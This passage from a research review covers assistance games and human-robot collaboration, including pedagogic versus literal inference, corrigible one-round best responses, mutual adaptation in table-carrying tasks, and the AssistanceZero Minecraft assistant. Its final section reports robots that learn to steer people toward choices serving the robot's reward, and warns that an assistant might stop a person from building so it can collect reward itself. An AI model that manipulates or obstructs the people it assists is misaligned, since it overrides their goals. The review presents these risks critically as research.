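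With four recipes and β at 5, the pragmatic robot and its pedagogic partner cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal pair. With β at 1, which made the teacher very noisy, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so teaching hardly helped. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, and the simulated people in its larger problems also taught the robot.

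In all these simulations, both players follow the same convention, but Fisac and colleagues point out that there may be several. A person could press a blue button to ask for the blue object or, if both players understood it that way, for the red one. Hadfield-Menell shows that in the assistive bandit, a person who uses their choices purely as a code can do arbitrarily badly if the machine decodes them by a different rule.

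### How real people teach

Ho and colleagues tested whether people act differently when they are teaching someone. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner which goal it was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people showing a partner swerved more often, perhaps to signal that they were heading diagonally for the corner.

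The second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles. A finishing tile was worth 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing how to do it wandered over several safe colours and doubled back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. Both groups earned as many points. A standard IRL algorithm, which had no model of teaching, learned the values of the colours better from the routes of people who were showing the task than from the routes of those only doing it.

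In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of each kind to every participant. The literal model was adequate for people doing the task (p = 0.15) but clearly failed for people showing it (p < 10⁻³⁹), so the extra wandering was not just noise. New participants then watched the routes and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were about 50 per cent higher when the person they watched was showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling observers that the route was meant to communicate raised the odds by only 14 per cent, and this benefit did not differ significantly between the two kinds of route. A pragmatic reading should help mainly when the other person is teaching, so the instruction may just have made observers pay more attention.

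So real people taught in the direction the model predicts, though not in every detail. In these tasks, they could teach only by moving around a grid. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of robots learning and asked how they would help. Some said they would demonstrate, while others would give praise or criticism, correct a movement, supply a map or deliberately leave the robot alone. These answers are intentions, since the participants couldn't intervene, but they make a single model of teaching look doubtful.

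Outside the laboratory, people may want to steer a machine more than to inform it. Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, surveyed participants after an experiment with a music player. Nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to influence what recommendation systems show them. Some ignore things they like so that the system won't show them too many more. A machine that took this behaviour literally would infer that they don't like those things.

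### The case for taking people literally

A machine's designer often can't know whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to wrongly assume that someone is teaching or to wrongly assume that they aren't. In their example, the pavement is known to be allowed, and the machine has to learn from where a person walks whether the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

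If the person walks on the pavement, a literal machine that started with even odds assigns a probability of two-thirds to grass being forbidden. A pragmatic machine assigns it a probability of one. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the pragmatic machine will wrongly conclude with certainty that grass is forbidden half the time. A literal machine watching a pedagogic person makes a milder mistake, since it is only less confident than it could be.

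Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where both players share a payoff. Write U(person, machine) for that payoff:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first step holds because the pragmatic machine is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second step requires only that pedagogic people do at least as well with a literal machine as literal people do. The third step holds because the literal machine is the best response to a literal person.

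The worst case for a literal machine is therefore never worse than the worst case for a pragmatic one, so literal reading is the safer assumption when the designer knows nothing about the person. If the designer knows that most users teach, a pragmatic machine could still be the better choice, because the proof doesn't compare its gains with teachers to its losses with everyone else.

Milli and Dragan then ran both machines on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic machine with literal people inferred the right colours significantly less often than a literal machine with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the literal machine did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic machine had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

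One reason is that people who are supposed to be teaching don't always do so. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's hardly changed. But the pragmatic machine was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

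A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better than either alone, but using it did not help the pragmatic machine infer the reward more accurately. Shah and colleagues' experiment with learned planners also showed that better prediction does not guarantee better inference. Milli and Dragan give a numerical example, but it partly depends on a machine that initially treats the goals as equally likely when one is twice as common. With the correct starting odds, the better predictor also gives more accurate inferences.

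### One round of best responses

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fisac make the opposite case, arguing that a literal machine can be impossible to correct and offering an efficient way to compute a pragmatic one.

In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The shape is either wide, which takes two more blocks at the side, or tall, which takes one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot does, and each correct block adds 1 to the reward while each wrong one subtracts 1. Lazarski and Fisac first merge all placements that differ only in where the structure stands or which way it faces, so that duplicate options don't distort the Boltzmann probabilities.

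A literal person who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so does this half the time. If the robot initially gives the wide shape probability b, a block at the side raises this to at most

2b / (1 + b)

however rational the robot thinks the person is. If b is 0.2, the limit is one third, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot takes that as proof of the tall shape and adds one at the side. Whenever b is below one third, the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does.

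The new method, *pragmatic–pedagogic best response*, runs through the levels once:

1. Work out what a literal person with each goal would do.
2. Work out how a literal robot would respond to each action, allowing for some random error.
3. Find the best action for a person who anticipates that robot.
4. Interpret the real person's action as the choice made in step 3, and respond to it.

When b is 0.2 and the imagined robot's β is 1, that robot follows a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block only 12 per cent of the time. For someone who wants the tall shape, starting at the side is therefore worth 1.32 and starting on top is worth 1.76. The two moves are equally good for the task itself, but the top block is less likely to confuse the robot. Someone who wants the wide shape still prefers to start at the side. The two goals now lead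 to different first moves, so the pragmatic robot can infer from a side block that the person wants the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round gives the best possible joint strategy whenever the goals' best actions don't overlap and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, whereas solving a general assistance game is usually intractable. In the block game, the person can get either shape from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out.

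They call such a robot *corrigible*, or open to correction. The result covers a narrow kind of correction, in which the person's goal is on the robot's list and one well-chosen move is enough to identify it. It does not cover whether a machine would let someone switch it off. It also depends on the person noticing small differences in value. With b at 0.2 and the person's β at 1, a side block would raise the probability of the wide shape to only 31 per cent, and the robot would still build the tall one. With the person's β at 10, the probability would reach 95 per cent. The differences get smaller if the imagined robot in step 2 makes fewer errors. Raising that robot's β from 1 to 10 shrinks the advantage of starting on top from 0.44 to about 0.0025.

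In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But it also responds to signals that nobody meant to send. A literal person who wants the tall shape will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then add a second side block. The average payoffs, for people who never err and want the wide shape one time in five, are:

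| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

This order matches the one Milli and Dragan proved, and the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of its users teach. The 70 per cent who taught in the tile experiment would be enough if they followed the model and the rest were literal. Lazarski and Fisac tested their robot only in simulation, so we don't know whether real builders who want the tall shape would think to start on top.

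## People and machines that adapt to each other

A builder who starts on top adapts to the robot in advance by predicting how it will respond. More often, people learn what a machine does by working with it and change their behaviour as they go. A human model fitted to their earlier behaviour can then fail.

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a person and a robot arm that each add a block to their own tower in every round. The robot earns a reward when its tower matches the person's. Suppose the blocks are green or orange, and the robot always picks green while it records the person. A person who avoids the robot's last colour nine times in ten will pick orange in 90 per cent of the rounds. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 will infer that this person values orange more than green by log 9, or about 2.2, although the person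 doesn't care about colour.

If the robot then switches to orange, it will probably match the person once. After that, the person moves to green and the robot matches them in only one round in ten. Refitting the model to the new rounds doesn't help, because the robot goes back to green and the person returns to orange. A robot that modelled the person's response could alternate between the colours and match them in nine rounds in ten.

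Other people would copy the robot's last colour or ignore it, and the same person may change from one habit to another. Parekh and Losey therefore give each person a strategy z for the current round and a rule f for changing it:

z_next = f(z, what happened in this round)

Their robot learns to predict both from what it sees and the rewards it gets. In two experiments with real people, a game of tag and the tower task, it earned more reward than earlier methods did.

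### A person with a short memory

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) uses a simpler rule for how people adapt. In the task, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either towards the door or away from it. Facing the door works better because the robot's sensor then has a view of the way out. The table turns only if both push in the same direction.

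In their *bounded-memory adaptation model*, the person acts as follows:

1. They look back over the last k steps and note which strategy they followed most often, and which the robot followed most often.
2. If the two differ, they switch to the robot's strategy with probability α, and otherwise keep their own.
3. Very occasionally, they do something else.

The parameter α is the person's *adaptability*, which ranges from 0 for someone who never gives way to 1 for someone who gives way at the first opportunity. The robot starts by treating five values of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If we ignore the occasional odd move, its estimate of the chance that the person will switch at the next step starts at 50 per cent, then falls to 25 per cent after one refusal and 17 per cent after two.

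The robot then has to choose between guiding the person and yielding. Suppose the better way of carrying the table is worth 20 and the other way 15, each wasted step multiplies the remaining value by 0.9, and the person's way succeeds at once if the robot yields. Insisting for one more step is worth

20α + 0.9 × 15 × (1 − α)

This is more than 15 if the chance of a switch is above 23 per cent. The robot therefore keeps insisting after one refusal and yields after the second. It would always insist if the better way were worth far more, and always yield if disagreement were heavily penalised.

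The length of the person's memory, k, matters too. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, reports a pilot study with 30 people in which the robot assumed that k was 1. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot kept switching strategies at the same time. The robot then mistook stubborn people for adaptable ones, because when they went back to their original strategy, they were returning to the strategy the robot had just used. Setting k to 3 corrected this, but the number of situations the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with k.

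### Who gave way, and whom they trusted

In the main experiment, participants went online, watched videos of the robot and clicked buttons to turn the table. The starting position made the worse strategy look quicker, and Nikolaidis kept only people who initially preferred it. After further exclusions for inattention, 69 people remained, split into three groups, each with a different robot. One robot always insisted on the better strategy. Another used the adaptation model. The third learned the person's preference by *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a round.

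With the adaptive robot, 57 per cent of people ended up using the better strategy, compared with 26 per cent after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the insistent robot used that strategy, because they couldn't finish otherwise. But people rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the insistent one (p = 0.048), and no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one, allowing a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

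The trust result is fragile. It only just reaches significance, and the adaptive and insistent robots did not differ significantly on satisfaction or on how well people thought they had collaborated. The task was also short, with a simulated table and little at stake for the participants.

Nikolaidis expected that if the robot yielded, people would trust it more and be more willing to follow it later. In a second experiment, 43 people did the task twice, with the robot's estimate of α reset in between. Trust rose among those who had refused to adapt (p < 0.001), but only 13 per cent of them changed strategy the second time. They had also become more confident in their own ability, and Nikolaidis thinks this is why they stayed with a method that had worked.

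Another experiment, with 58 people, tested whether those who adapted to a robot in the table task would also adapt when passing one in a corridor. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79 per cent did so again in the corridor, while only half of those who had adapted to the robot adapted again. A robot can therefore expect, with some confidence, that a person who was stubborn in one task will be stubborn in the next, but a person's adapting once is little guide to whether they will adapt again.

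### A robot that fails on purpose

People can respond to a robot without copying its strategy. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who learns what the robot can and can't do. The person and the robot clear a table together, and both score one point for each object that ends up in a bin. At first, the person doesn't know that the robot may knock a bin of cups off the table when it reaches for the nearer bottle, or that it can't lift the farther bottle while there is water in it.

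| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The person has their own version of this table in mind, which may be wrong, and picks the action with the highest reward in it given the robot's current action. After seeing the robot act, they learn the correct numbers for that row with probability α, and nothing about the other rows. This is called *partial adaptation*. The person wants full bins throughout, but the reward they act on changes from round to round, so an observer who mistook that reward for what the person wants would conclude that their goal had changed.

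With three rounds and α at 0.9, the robot's best first move is to try both bottles at once. It scores nothing in the first round, but the person probably sees why and empties the bottle next time, so the expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56. A robot that assumes *complete adaptation*, in which one demonstration teaches the person the whole table, starts with the nearer bottle to collect a point and calculates an expected total of 8.56. But if the person learns only the row they have seen, they don't empty the bottle in the second round, and the expected total is 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

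In an experiment with 60 people, the robot that assumed partial adaptation scored 42 per cent more when it had to infer whether people had learned, and 52 per cent more when the experimenter asked people and told the robot their answers (p < 0.001 for the two settings together). The advantage was smaller than in the calculation partly because four of the ten people in one complete-adaptation group emptied the bottle without seeing the robot fail. In simulations of other tasks, the advantage shrank over many rounds because people eventually learn the whole table anyway.

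Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that the roles here are the reverse of those in an assistance game. The robot knows the reward and the person has to learn it.

### Building houses with a simulated partner

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues has to work out which house the person wants to build, because only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10, and there are ten types of block, counting empty space. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

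An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped, because placing blocks usually lost reward early in training and it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the block at each location and the person's next move, and a search through possible future moves uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated person, the assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

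Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two were programs trained only to earn reward, one of them close to Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had played nine games alone and nine with an experienced player helping. The other three, called piKL models, planned by searching for moves that earned reward but stayed close to what the imitation model would do. The table shows six of the eight.

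| Simulated person | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with a helper | House finished after 10 minutes, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation of people with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation of all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
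| Imitation of all games, with planning | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

A model with an error of 1.89 gives people's actual moves a typical probability of about 15 per cent, while one with an error of 12.23 gives them about one in 200,000. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small errors built up over a game, and the simulated person fell far behind real people. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the pace much more realistic. Assistants trained with the planning versions also worked best with the other simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose the last model in the table.

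Each model predicted the kind of game it was trained on better than the other model did. The gap was small, so having a helper did not change people's moves much here. But the helper was a skilled human in every recording, and people may respond differently to a machine that makes strange mistakes.

Sixteen new people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several liked how it learned from corrections. When the person broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others.

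The simulated person can react to such events, because the imitation models take earlier moves into account. (The formal definition of the game leaves these out, but predictions were worse without them.) But the way the simulated person reacts is learned from the recordings and doesn't change as the assistant gets better. A real person who discovers that the assistant extends every correction might start breaking one block on purpose and leave the rest to it, and the training wouldn't prepare the assistant for that. The goal is also fixed for the whole game. The experiment shows that a fixed model can be good enough for a short task with a new partner, but no one took part for long enough to show how people adapt.

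### When both sides learn

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study what is possible when neither side's policy is fixed. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current preference θ, which can change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original assistance game, the assistant sees its reward.

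As with the coloured buttons, several codes may work equally well if both sides use the same one. But if the person changes how they signal and the assistant changes how it interprets the signals at the same time, they will go on misunderstanding each other.

*Assistance regret* measures how much they lose. It compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, one for each side, chosen with hindsight:

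regret = c × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward they earned)

If c is 1, the comparison is with the best pair itself. That pair is hard to find because even with only 10 possible preferences and five actions for each side, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that two efficient learning algorithms, one for each side, can achieve low regret with c at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The pair's average reward is then at least 63 per cent of the best possible, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over time. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP equals NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Few computer scientists believe that RP equals NP.

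The 63 per cent comes from the way the algorithm avoids listing all the pairs. It first solves an easier problem in which the assistant may mix its responses, and then picks one response to each human action at random, using the mixture's probabilities. Suppose any of k signals could serve a preference, and the mixture gives each a 1/k chance of getting the right response. The chance that at least one gets it is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is 75 per cent for two signals, 67 per cent for five, and approaches 63 per cent as k grows.

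To coordinate, the person changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The person's algorithm works out a good pair of policies from the preferences so far and follows the person's policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it changes the plan about √T times over T rounds. An assistant that has to keep up with S changes loses about √(TS), which is T^(3/4) when S is √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 changes and a loss of 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the person can announce each new plan through a sequence of actions, and the loss grows only as √T, the best possible rate.

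These guarantees concern total reward in the long run, and may become useful only after a very long time. With five actions on each side, the main term of the general bound is about 25 × T^(3/4), again ignoring constants and logarithms. This exceeds the total reward available until T reaches about 390,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

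The assistant can use any algorithm that tracks changes well enough, but the person has to follow a particular algorithm that includes planning for both sides. This assumes much more about people than Boltzmann rationality does, and nobody has tested whether real people behave even approximately this way.

### Bad habits and steering

Partners who adapt to each other can settle on a poor convention. If two people are used to carrying a table the worse of two ways, for example, the first to change brings the table to a halt. Conventions can also be useful, but it is difficult to get the useful ones without the poor ones. As an example of a useful convention, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) describe partners who gradually specialise in the jobs they do best, in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*.

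The table-carrying robot tried to prevent a bad habit by insisting at the start, which worked for just over half of the people. It yielded to the others, and this seems to have confirmed their habit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee rules out keeping a convention worth 0.6 forever when the best is worth 1, but it allows one worth 0.65. AssistanceZero and its simulated partner can't drift into a new convention during training, or discover a better one together, because the partner doesn't learn.

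Habits that form over months are harder to study. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 review of 50 works, found mutual adaptation in only seven, and in 23 neither the people nor the machines adapted. The review also describes a risk that people who repeatedly see a machine's advice lose the separate knowledge that made them useful partners.

A more serious objection is that a machine that can predict how people adapt can also steer them, as the table-carrying robot is designed to do. Nikolaidis defends this on the grounds that the robot has information the person lacks and gives way to people who won't be led. But the robot treats a refusal only as evidence of stubbornness. If someone refuses because turning the other way hurts their back, the robot lowers its estimate of α and leaves its estimate of the best strategy unchanged. It will still lead a more accommodating person with the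 same bad back into the painful turn. In an assistance game, the refusal would also count as evidence about what the person wants.

A machine can learn to steer people without anyone designing it to. Parekh and Losey's robot gets more reward for blocks that are easy for it to reach, and it learns to act in ways that make people choose those blocks. With a shared reward, influencing the person increases the machine's reward only if it serves the person's goal, but this protection is easy to lose. While trying to make the standard algorithm work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

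Even a shared reward does not protect a person from an assistant that can change what the person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rule out such influence by fixing the whole sequence of preferences before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds.
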